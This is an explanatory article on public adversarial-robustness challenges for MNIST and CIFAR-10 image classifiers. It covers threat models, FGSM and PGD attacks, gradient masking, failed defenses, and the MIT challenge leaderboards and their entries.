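# Standing public robustness challenges on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and unrestricted adversarial examples

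## Adversarial examples and the trouble with defense claims before 2017

A standing robustness challenge is a published machine-learning model, or a public contest for such models, that stays open to attack for a long or unlimited time, with results listed publicly. The models here are image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "7" or "truck". Their makers claim that the label stays correct even when someone deliberately alters the picture, and they invite outsiders to prove them wrong.

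By 2017 researchers had published a string of defenses with impressive scores, and other researchers had broken many of them, usually within a year. Standing public challenges were a response to this problem. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened two in 2017, on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited attacks on the models and described the method used to train them. In 2018 other researchers proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, a looser contest in which any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle could count as an attack. Similar leaderboards followed for models trained with TRADES, a 2019 method.

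### Pictures, small changes and the allowed ball

MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and a computer stores it as a list of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and is stored as 3,072 numbers, because every pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Ordinary neural networks can classify both datasets accurately. With standard training, Mądry and colleagues' networks reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

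An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a model give a wrong answer. In the classic case, the attacker starts with an image the model labels correctly and changes it so slightly that a person would still give it the same label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered MNIST digits this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and found that one of their networks mislabeled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

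"Slightly" needs a definition, or nobody can say whether an attack was fair. Researchers therefore state a threat model: the limits on what the attacker may change and on what the attacker knows. The most common limit on changes uses the L-infinity distance, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define as the largest change to any single pixel value:

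distance(x, x′) = max( |x₁ − x₁′|, …, |xₙ − xₙ′| )

The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images that differ from it by at most ε in every pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel at once.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges use different radii. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the radius is 0.3, so a black background pixel can rise to a dark grey of 0.3 and a white stroke can fall to 0.7. People can still read the digits after such a large change because MNIST pixels show little more than "ink" or "no ink". A radius above 0.5 would make the exercise pointless, as Mądry and colleagues note, because the attacker could then turn every picture into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, the radius is 8. That is about 3% of the range, compared with 30% on MNIST, and the change is hard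 to notice.

The ball is a convenient but crude stand-in for human perception. A handwritten 7 shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to anyone, yet the pixels along its edges may change from 0 to 1, which puts the image far outside the ball. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance measure captures perceptual similarity perfectly, but still used the standard ones.

### Attacking in one step, or in many

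Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the output fits the correct label. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the picture to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which has one number per pixel showing whether the loss rises or falls as that pixel brightens, and how fast.

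The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Only the sign counts. Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

For example, a classifier might compute the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ for a two-pixel image x and answer "A" if s is positive and "B" if it is negative. For x = (0.6, 0.3), s = 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the classifier answers A, which we assume is correct. With the usual loss for such a classifier, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at x is about (−0.85, +1.28), and its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.1 each, which gives (0.5, 0.4). The new score is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the answer changes to B.

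Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, each of size α, and recomputes the gradient every time:

x(t+1) = Project[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

"Project" means that any pixel that has left the ball goes back to the nearest allowed value. In the example the ball allows values from 0.5 to 0.7 for the first pixel and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the second. With α = 0.04 the attack runs like this:

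| Step | Picture | Score s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.30 | A |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.34) | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.38) | −0.10 | B |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.42), projected to (0.50, 0.40) | −0.20 | B |

Both attacks end in the same corner because the toy classifier is linear. Its gradient points the same way everywhere, so FGSM already finds the worst point in the ball. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and a single long step may overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and up to 20 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, starting from a random point inside the ball. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

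Real images are easier to attack than the two-pixel toy example because they have more pixels. If every weight in a linear classifier has size 1, moving each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 0.02 for the two-pixel image and by 7.84 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because many changes, each too small to matter alone, add up to a large change in the output.

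### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, which is computed using the model's weights. An attack made with full access to the model, including its weights, is a white-box attack. Keeping the weights secret may not protect a model, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture that fools one model frequently fools another trained for the same task. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and tries the resulting pictures on the hidden target.

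Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker who sees only a remote classifier's output labels can fool it. They sent inputs to the classifier, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and attacked the substitute to produce adversarial images. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabeled 84.24% of these images. After 800 queries each, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. The researchers had trained all three target models themselves, through the companies' services, on handwritten digits.

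### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For the true value, an image counts only if the model correctly labels every picture in the ball around it. There are too many pictures to test them all. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8 allows up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, so the ball can contain 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits.

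Evaluators run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. An attack examines only a few points in the ball around each image, so it can miss adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Combining attacks can tighten this bound. If one attack fools the model on 3 of 10 images and another on 4, with 2 images in common, together they fool it on 5 and give a bound of 50%, compared with 70% and 60% separately. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an audit of newly published defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that an attacker has to find only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. A mathematical proof could show this, but Carlini and Wagner judged proof far harder in practice, and every attempt up to 2016 had needed approximations.

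A network's accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and the bound can be far too high. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network only on FGSM images. It scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than on unaltered images, but 0.0% under PGD with the same radius. FGSM produces such a narrow range of images that the network had learned to recognize those and little else.

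Gradient masking can also make a defense look more robust than it is. Papernot and colleagues use the term for defenses that leave the attacker without useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. Multiplying the two-pixel classifier's score by 100 has this effect. The picture (0.6, 0.3) now scores 30, so the model's probability for A is 1 minus roughly 0.0000000000001, which a 32-bit number stores as exactly 1. A program working from the stored value computes a loss and gradient of 0. FGSM then adds nothing, PGD started from the picture never moves, and the evaluator records the model as robust. But multiplying by 100 does not change the sign of any score, so the picture (0.5, 0.4) still gets the answer B. An attacker can find it immediately by dividing the score by 100, or by attacking the original classifier and transferring the result.

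A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a transfer attack that beats a direct attack is a sign that something is interfering with the direct one. Papernot and colleagues saw this in a digit classifier trained on FGSM images of radius 0.15. At radius 0.3, direct FGSM fooled it 10.12% of the time, while images transferred from a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. The gap nearly vanished when they trained the same kind of model at radius 0.3, with success rates of 0.91% for the direct attack and 1.31% for the transferred one. These low rates still give only an upper bound on the model's robustness, and FGSM is a weak attack.

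### Defensive distillation

The best-known defense to fail in these years masked its gradients in almost exactly the same way as the toy example. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature. They then trained a second network of the same shape on the first one's probabilities, again at temperature T, and ran the second network with T set back to 1. The success rate of their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the gain to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of as much as 10³⁰.

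Shrunken gradients are a minor numerical problem for an attacker. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, so they saturate the softmax when T is set back to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the average size of the logits at 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. In their July 2016 note *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

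That same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper confirmed this and found that FGSM still failed after they rescaled the logits, which they could not explain. But FGSM was another fixed attack, and a weak one. Carlini and Wagner's own new attacks, which work directly on the logits, succeeded on every image under each of three distance measures. On MNIST, they needed an average L-infinity change of 0.18 for distilled networks and 0.16 for ordinary ones. FGSM images that Papernot and colleagues crafted on an undistilled substitute also transferred to the distilled model, fooling it at every temperature they tried.

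### Ten detectors

Some researchers then gave up on labeling adversarial examples correctly and tried to flag them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven recent papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered three kinds of attacker: one unaware that a detector was in place, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters. (They measured the size of a change by Euclidean distance, so their figures do not translate into L-infinity radii.)

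Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even against attacks that did not take them into account. The other four worked only against such attacks. One method added an extra output class, "adversarial", and caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the retrained network, it succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images that appeared on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels of natural images are almost always zero, while ordinary attacks change them.

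The hardest of the ten detectors to defeat ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged inputs on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner wrote an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defense under test, but the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. Had they stopped there, the defense would have looked fairly robust against a white-box adversary. They worked out that the quantity they were optimizing varied too much in scale for their optimization method, replaced it with an average over many fixed copies of the randomized network, and reached 98% success. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, though people still could not see them. This was the only one of the ten that they declined to call completely broken.

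### Letting outsiders choose the attack

In these cases, the people who proposed a defense also chose the attacks that tested it. This can go wrong even when they act in good faith. A defender tries existing attacks, perhaps adapts one, and has little reason to continue once the results look good, whereas an attacker whose first attempt fails keeps going to find out why. Outsiders who wanted to check a defense often had to rebuild it first. For seven of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner could not get the code even after writing to the researchers.

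In a standing challenge, a defense's developers publish the model or the code, fix the threat model and the test images, and let anyone choose an attack and try it. The score is the lowest accuracy any attack has reached, so it can only fall. Mądry and colleagues said they invited outside attacks because these would measure the robustness of their networks more accurately and might produce new attack methods. However long the challenge runs, the score remains an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack. A score that has stopped falling is stronger evidence of robustness if skilled attackers have tried hard to lower it.

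## 2017: two robust models, secret weights and an open invitation

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small, on average, over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and δ for any change that stays inside the ball. The maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed image with the highest loss. The minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that give even this image a low loss. If the maximum is small for an image, no image in its ball has a high loss. The formula was appealing because it covered every allowed attack, not just the known ones.

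### Training on pictures made to fool the network

Adversarial training works on both problems in turn. For each batch of training images, the program picks a random starting point in the ball around each image, runs PGD against the current weights, and then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. It runs a new attack for the next batch because the weights have changed.

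The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂, correctly labels the picture (0.6, 0.3) as A but labels the worst point in the ball, (0.5, 0.4), as B. Suppose each training update subtracts the full gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An update on the original picture changes the weights to about 2.26 and −2.87, and the worst point then scores −0.02, which is still B. An update on the worst point instead changes the weights to about 2.27 and −2.78. The worst point then scores 0.03, so the classifier labels every point in the ball as A.

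Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM images, but such networks can collapse under PGD, as the MIT group's own CIFAR-10 network did. The new method depended on PGD coming close to the true maximum loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one. The attacks ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient attacks rarely find points with much higher loss than those PGD finds. The group acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

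They also needed a reason to believe that updating on the worst picture lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, guarantees this only for smooth functions and exact maximizers. These neural networks have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. The group therefore relied on the observation that the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

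On MNIST, each update with this method takes about 41 times as much computation as an ordinary update, because it needs 40 gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights. The method also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify digits through ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they assigned every image to the same class.

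### The two networks and what the paper claimed

The MNIST network was small for its time. It had two convolutional layers, which scanned the picture with 32 and then 64 small filters, and a final hidden layer of 1,024 units. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step kept only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. Training used the 40-step PGD attack.

For CIFAR-10 the group used a residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, and made its layers ten times wider than standard. Training used only seven PGD steps, each of size 2. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), which compares training recipes, lists further settings for this model: 200 passes through the training data in batches of 128 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped after passes 100 and 150.

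The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues reported on the 10,000 test images of each dataset were:

| Test | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same MNIST network fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM, and the wide CIFAR-10 network fell to 3.5% under PGD. The robust models did much better under attack but were less accurate on unaltered images, by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

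One run of 40 PGD steps left the MNIST network's accuracy at 93.2%, while 100 steps from 20 different starting points lowered it to 89.3%. An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have overstated the network's robustness by almost four percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", although they called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

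### How the challenges worked

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) opened the MNIST challenge in late June 2017 on a public web page that held the code, rules and leaderboard. They opened the CIFAR-10 challenge, set up the same way, in July.

The organizers published the training code, the network architecture and two trained networks for each dataset, one trained adversarially and one ordinarily. They kept the weights of the network under attack secret, which ruled out a direct white-box attack. Because the code was public, attackers did not have to rebuild the defense, as Carlini and Wagner often had to, and the defense could not rely on its method being secret. The organizers also withheld the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. With the seed and the public code, an attacker might have reproduced the secret network or something very close to it.

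Because the weights were secret, the organizers could have replaced a model that was doing badly without anyone noticing. To guard against this, they published the SHA-256 digest of each model file, a 64-character string computed from the file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest, so publishing it committed the organizers to one file without revealing the weights. Once they released the file, anyone could compute its digest and compare it with the published one. The digest could not prove that the organizers had used this file to score the entries, but an entrant could check that by running an old submission through the released network.

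An entry was a single data file containing altered versions of all 10,000 test images. Because every entry covered the same images, nobody could improve a score by choosing the easy ones. Entrants emailed the file and did not have to share code, though the organizers strongly encouraged them to disclose their methods.

The organizers then ran a public script that checked that no pixel in the submitted file had changed by more than the radius and measured the secret network's accuracy on the images. Entrants could run the same script before submitting, so disputes about whether an attack had stayed within the radius were unlikely.

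The reply contained the overall accuracy and the network's prediction for every image, so entrants could have combined the successful images from several files. For example, if one file fooled the network on 500 images and a second fooled it on 400 others, a third could have fooled it on all 900. The rules did not limit the number of entries, but having to email each one and wait for an answer made large-scale probing impractical.

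An attack went to the top of the leaderboard if it was valid and beat every attack already there. The organizers might also list a weaker attack if it was of a new type. They left out all other attacks, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people tried.

### The MNIST leaderboard

The organizers started the MNIST leaderboard with four standard attacks of their own. Outside entries followed from Florian Tramèr of Stanford University, an anonymous entrant, and the team behind the AdvGAN attack. The table gives each accuracy as the number of images misclassified out of 10,000.

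| Date (2017) | Submitted by | Attack | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28 | Organizers | PGD on the public adversarially trained network | 97.79% | 221 |
| June 28 | Organizers | FGSM on the public adversarially trained network | 97.66% | 234 |
| August 27 | Anonymous | Gaussian filter on selected pixels, public adversarially trained network | 97.33% | 267 |
| June 28 | Organizers | PGD on the public ordinary network | 96.81% | 319 |
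| June 28 | Organizers | FGSM on the public ordinary network, CW loss | 96.08% | 392 |
| June 29 | Florian Tramèr | FGSM on "model B", CW loss | 94.36% | 564 |
| July 5 | Florian Tramèr | PGD on three adversarially trained copies | 93.54% | 646 |
| September 25 | AdvGAN team | AdvGAN | 92.76% | 724 |

The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, measures the gap between the logit of the correct label and the highest logit among the wrong ones. The other attacks by the organizers used cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The anonymous entry was weaker than four attacks already on the leaderboard, so it was presumably listed because it was a new type of attack.

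All the organizers' attacks did badly. An adversarially trained network of this design mislabels about 120 unaltered digits, so their best entry added fewer than 300 errors. One-step FGSM did slightly better than PGD on the adversarially trained source, although PGD is much stronger when the attacker has the target's weights. PGD fits its images closely to the network it attacks, and some of the weaknesses it exploits may not exist in another network.

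Tramèr beat all four the next day. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used model B in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. It has three convolutional layers with larger filters than those of the secret network, and during training it ignores a random fifth of the input pixels (dropout). Their experiments showed why an attacker might prefer a substitute with a different architecture. They trained several digit classifiers on FGSM images and attacked each one directly and with pictures from other networks. One classifier mislabeled only 3.7% of digits under a direct FGSM attack but 29.3% of the FGSM pictures made on model B. The direct attack was less effective because training had distorted the classifier's gradients, a form of gradient masking. The MIT network made far fewer errors against model B, 564 or 5.6%.

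For his second entry, Tramèr attacked three networks with the same design as the secret one, each trained adversarially and independently. Anyone with enough computing time could train such copies using the published code. They differed from the target only in their random seed, so they classified digits in similar but not identical ways. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a separate contest, explains that attackers target several networks at once because an image that fools every network in a group is more likely to fool one outside it.

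A common way to attack several networks at once is to add up their losses and follow the gradient of the total. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the first copy's loss by 0.2 but lowers the other two copies' losses by 0.3 each. An attack on the first copy alone would brighten the pixel, but the joint attack darkens it because brightening lowers the total loss by 0.4. Adding the losses tends to cancel out quirks of a single copy and preserve weaknesses that all three share, which the secret network probably has too.

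Errors rose from 221 with one public adversarially trained network to 646 with three copies. Some of that rise may have come from other differences, such as the number of PGD steps or restarts. In the MIT group's own tests, PGD images from a single independently trained copy had already reduced the accuracy of a network of the same design to between 95.7% and 96.0%, well below the 97.79% on the board. Tramèr's entry was still stronger than any of these attacks.

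Copies like these take work to train. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on black-box attacks, describes this as the main weakness of transfer attacks, because the attacker has to train substitutes as robust as the defender's model and may still fail if the defender finds a way to reduce transfer.

### AdvGAN

The last and best entry used a different kind of attack. FGSM and PGD compute a new change for each picture from the gradient. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce the change. It takes an image x and returns a change G(x), and the altered picture is x + G(x). Training adjusts the generator to lower a sum of three terms:

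L = L(fool) + α · L(real) + β · L(size)

The first term is small when the classifier under attack gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The second comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered pictures from real ones while the generator learns to make this hard. The third grows when the change to the picture exceeds a chosen size. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

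The discriminator is meant to keep the images close to real digits, and it also seems to help the attack succeed. Xiao and colleagues reported that attacks within the radius of 0.3 on MNIST succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three terms and 91.1% without the discriminator's term. Once trained, the generator needs no further access to the classifier. It altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimizes each image separately.

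When the attacker cannot see the target's weights, the generator needs a substitute classifier to train against. Xiao and colleagues built one by distillation, training a network to copy the target's outputs. When they did this once, on ordinary images, the attack fooled one undefended MNIST classifier only 30.7% of the time. The substitute had learned to match the target on normal digits but not on altered ones. They then alternated between improving the generator against the current substitute and retraining the substitute on the target's outputs for the generator's newest images. This raised the success rate on the same classifier to 93.4%, and on two CIFAR-10 classifiers from 10.3% to 78.5% and from 13.3% to 81.8%.

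The alternating method needs to query the target repeatedly, which is difficult when results arrive by email. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they adapted it to the secret MNIST network. They could have used the public network or their own copies as substitutes, as Tramèr did, but this is a guess.

They described the result as first place "with 92.76% accuracy", which can mislead, because the figure is the defending network's accuracy. The network mislabeled 724 of the 10,000 digits under AdvGAN's attack, about 600 more than it would probably have mislabeled without the attack. AdvGAN beat Tramèr's best entry by 78 images.

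The results still corrected one figure in the paper. Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 95% accuracy under transfer attacks on MNIST, and Tramèr pushed accuracy below 95% on the second day of the contest. But no black-box attack on the board brought it near the 89.3% (about 1,070 errors) that the group had measured with white-box PGD. Keeping the weights secret made the contest easier for the defenders than the paper's white-box tests, so three months of outside attacks did not tighten their main claim.

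### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

A copy of the CIFAR-10 challenge page with entries up to August 2018, eight months after black-box submissions closed, lists only four black-box attacks, all from the organizers and dated July 12, 2017. PGD on the public adversarially trained network reduced the secret model's accuracy to 63.39%, or 3,661 errors. The same attack with the CW loss reduced it to 64.38%, and FGSM with the CW loss to 67.25%. FGSM on the public ordinary network reduced it only to 85.23%, slightly below the 87.3% that the paper reported on unaltered images.

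This last result is the opposite of what happened on the MNIST board, where the organizers' attacks worked better when they started from the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, pictures that fooled an ordinary classifier rarely fooled a robust one, so an attacker needed an adversarially trained substitute, and the wide network took much more compute to train than the small MNIST one. This may have discouraged entrants.

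People may have tried even though the board was empty, since an ordinary attack that left accuracy above 63.39% would not have appeared. Madry and colleagues extended the deadline "due to requests", so at least some people were interested. No outsider had lowered the score, so 63.39% reflects only what the defenders achieved against their own model. Their white-box PGD attack had already cut accuracy to 45.8% on a network trained the same way.

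### The deadlines and the release of the weights

Madry and colleagues had planned to keep each challenge open for about two months and then publish the weights. On September 14, 2017, they extended the MNIST challenge to October 15, citing increased interest. AdvGAN's winning entry arrived on September 25. The organizers stopped accepting black-box entries on October 15 and released the secret MNIST network on October 19.

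The organizers moved the CIFAR-10 deadline from September 15 to October 15, but did not release the CIFAR-10 network until December 10, when they also closed the black-box contest. With the networks released, anyone could compute their gradients directly. They opened white-box leaderboards for MNIST on November 6 and for CIFAR-10 on December 10, and kept the same file format for entries.

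## 2017 to 2022: weights released, and four years of white-box attacks

Madry and colleagues started the MNIST white-box board with six of their own attacks, all using the released weights. FGSM left the network 96.40% accurate with the CW loss and 96.36% with cross-entropy. A single 100-step run of PGD lowered accuracy to 93.04% with the CW loss and 92.52% with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy result was only slightly below the 92.76% that AdvGAN had reached without access to the weights. Repeating PGD from 50 random starting points and keeping any successful attack lowered accuracy to 89.71% with the CW loss and 89.62% with cross-entropy.

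Outsiders then posted twelve attacks to the leaderboard, lowering the figure to 88.00%. The last column of the table gives the errors each entry added to the previous best.

| Date | Submitted by | Attack | Accuracy | Errors | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 6, 2017 | Organizers | PGD, 50 random starts | 89.62% | 1,038 | |
| May 23, 2018 | Samarth Gupta | Logit difference for a chosen target label | 88.85% | 1,115 | 77 |
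| Aug 13, 2018 | Tianhang Zheng | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 1,121 | 6 |
| Jan 6, 2019 | Shiqi Wang | Interval attacks | 88.59% | 1,141 | 20 |
| Jan 13, 2019 | Tianhang Zheng | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% | 1,144 | 3 |
| Feb 28, 2019 | Shiqi Wang | Interval attacks | 88.42% | 1,158 | 14 |
| Aug 28, 2019 | Sven Gowal | MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 1,164 | 6 |
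| Oct 16, 2019 | Zhuanghua Liu | First-order adversary with quantized gradients | 88.32% | 1,168 | 4 |
| Jan 14, 2020 | Francesco Croce | Square Attack | 88.25% | 1,175 | 7 |
| Feb 15, 2020 | Yusuke Tashiro | PGD with output-diversified initialization | 88.13% | 1,187 | 12 |
| "Feb 29, 2019" | Tianhang Zheng | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% | 1,194 | 7 |
| Oct 28, 2020 | Chen Wan | PCROS Attack | 88.04% | 1,196 | 2 |
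| Aug 30, 2021 | Siyuan Yi | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | 1,200 | 4 |

The board dates the 88.06% entry February 29, 2019, but 2019 had no February 29. The entry probably belongs to 2020, a leap year. A score of 88.06% in early 2019 would have kept the next four attacks from ever leading the board, yet *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) claimed first place with 88.36% that October.

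### What restarts buy

The organizers added 290 errors, raising the total from 748 to 1,038, by running PGD from 50 starting points instead of one. The twelve outside entries then added 162 more between them.

PGD climbs toward a nearby peak of the loss, and a deep network's loss has many peaks, so the result depends on where the attack starts. If a share p of the starting points around an image leads to an adversarial example, n random starts find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 2%, 50 starts succeed 64% of the time. When p = 0.1%, 50 starts succeed 5% of the time and 1,800 starts succeed 83% of the time. Restarts quickly find adversarial examples for the easy images, but each further image takes more computation.

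Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind tested how far plain PGD could go on the challenge network by tuning settings that most researchers copied from earlier papers. They usually started by replacing the sign of the gradient with Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step using past gradients, and cutting the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. With the same 100 steps and 50 starts as the organizers, their tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 89.03%, which is 59 more errors. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts, it reached 88.21%, another 82 errors for 360 times the computation. This result never appeared on the board, but it would have led at the time, ahead of the new method that the same paper introduced.

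### Moving the images together

PGD attacks each image separately. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) altered a batch of images together, with each image influencing the others. They reasoned that a model's risk is an average over a distribution of images, so an attacker should look for the worst distribution of altered images. Their attack tries to raise the average loss and push the altered images away from the distribution of natural ones.

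A program cannot handle the whole distribution, so they approximated it with batches of 100 to 200 test images. In the version that did best on MNIST, each step moves image i as follows:

xᵢ ← Project[ xᵢ + α · sign( gᵢ + (c/M) · Σⱼ ( K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · gⱼ + rᵢⱼ ) ) ]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at image i, M is the number of images in the batch, and c is a constant. K measures the similarity of two images. It equals 1 when they are identical and shrinks toward 0 as they become more different. The term rᵢⱼ pushes image i away from image j. With c = 0, or with a batch of one image, the rule becomes ordinary PGD.

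Suppose an image's own gradient at one pixel is 0.1, so PGD would brighten the pixel, while the similarity-weighted average over the batch is −0.3. Zheng and colleagues used c = 1.1 on MNIST. With that value, and leaving out the push, the sum is 0.1 + 1.1 × (−0.3) = −0.23, so the attack darkens the pixel.

With 200 steps and 50 random starts each, PGD lowered the network's accuracy to 89.49% and the new attack lowered it to 88.79%, a difference of 70 images. PGD scattered its changes across the frame, while the new attack concentrated them around the digit. The reason sharing gradients would help an attacker is less clear than the theory suggests. The other images' gradients may sometimes move an image off a poor local maximum where its own gradient would have left it.

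Zheng and colleagues believed their attack was the only one using gradients alone that could outperform PGD under the L-infinity limit. But Gupta's entry, which the board also describes as a first-order attack, had reached 88.85% on the same network three months earlier. Zheng's second entry combined results from several settings of the attack.

They also attacked the public adversarially trained network, whose accuracy fell to 88.7%, almost the same as the secret network's. The secret network was evidently not unusually strong.

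### Following the slope of a region

Mądry and colleagues had trusted PGD because, in their test, 100,000 random starts ended at very similar losses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, repeated the test on two MNIST digits that their new attack could turn into adversarial examples but PGD could not. PGD failed from all 100,000 starts and again ended at similar losses. The new attack found more than 50,000 adversarial examples from the same number of starts.

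Similar losses from many starts can therefore mean that PGD keeps missing the same region. Wang and colleagues picked the two digits because PGD failed on them, so the test does not show how common such images are.

Their attack replaces the gradient at a point with a slope for a whole region. It relies on bound propagation, which calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed over a range of inputs. Their version produces two parallel lines, one below the output and one above it. In their example, an input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 2x and 2x + 3. The "interval gradient" is the slope of the two lines, 2. If the output is falling at a particular x, PGD would step to the left, but the interval gradient points to the right, where both limits are higher.

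The attack repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small box around the current picture and widen it until the calculated limits no longer rule out a wrong answer, or until it reaches half the allowed radius.
2. Compute the interval gradient for the box and move the picture along it.
3. Return any pixel that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value, and stop if the network now gives a wrong label.

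If the network still classifies the input correctly after a fixed number of rounds, the attack switches to PGD, starting from the point it has reached. PGD is needed because the limits are too loose to locate an exact peak. A wide box gives loose limits and a misleading slope, while a very small one gives little more information than the ordinary gradient.

Wang and colleagues reported that the attack fooled the challenge network 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for PGD, and described this as a 61% improvement. The baseline was weak, because 7.2% is about what one PGD run achieved on the leaderboard, and the organizers had already raised the error rate to 10.4% by using 50 starts. In January 2019, interval attacks fooled the network on 20 more images than the best previous entry, and in February they added another 14.

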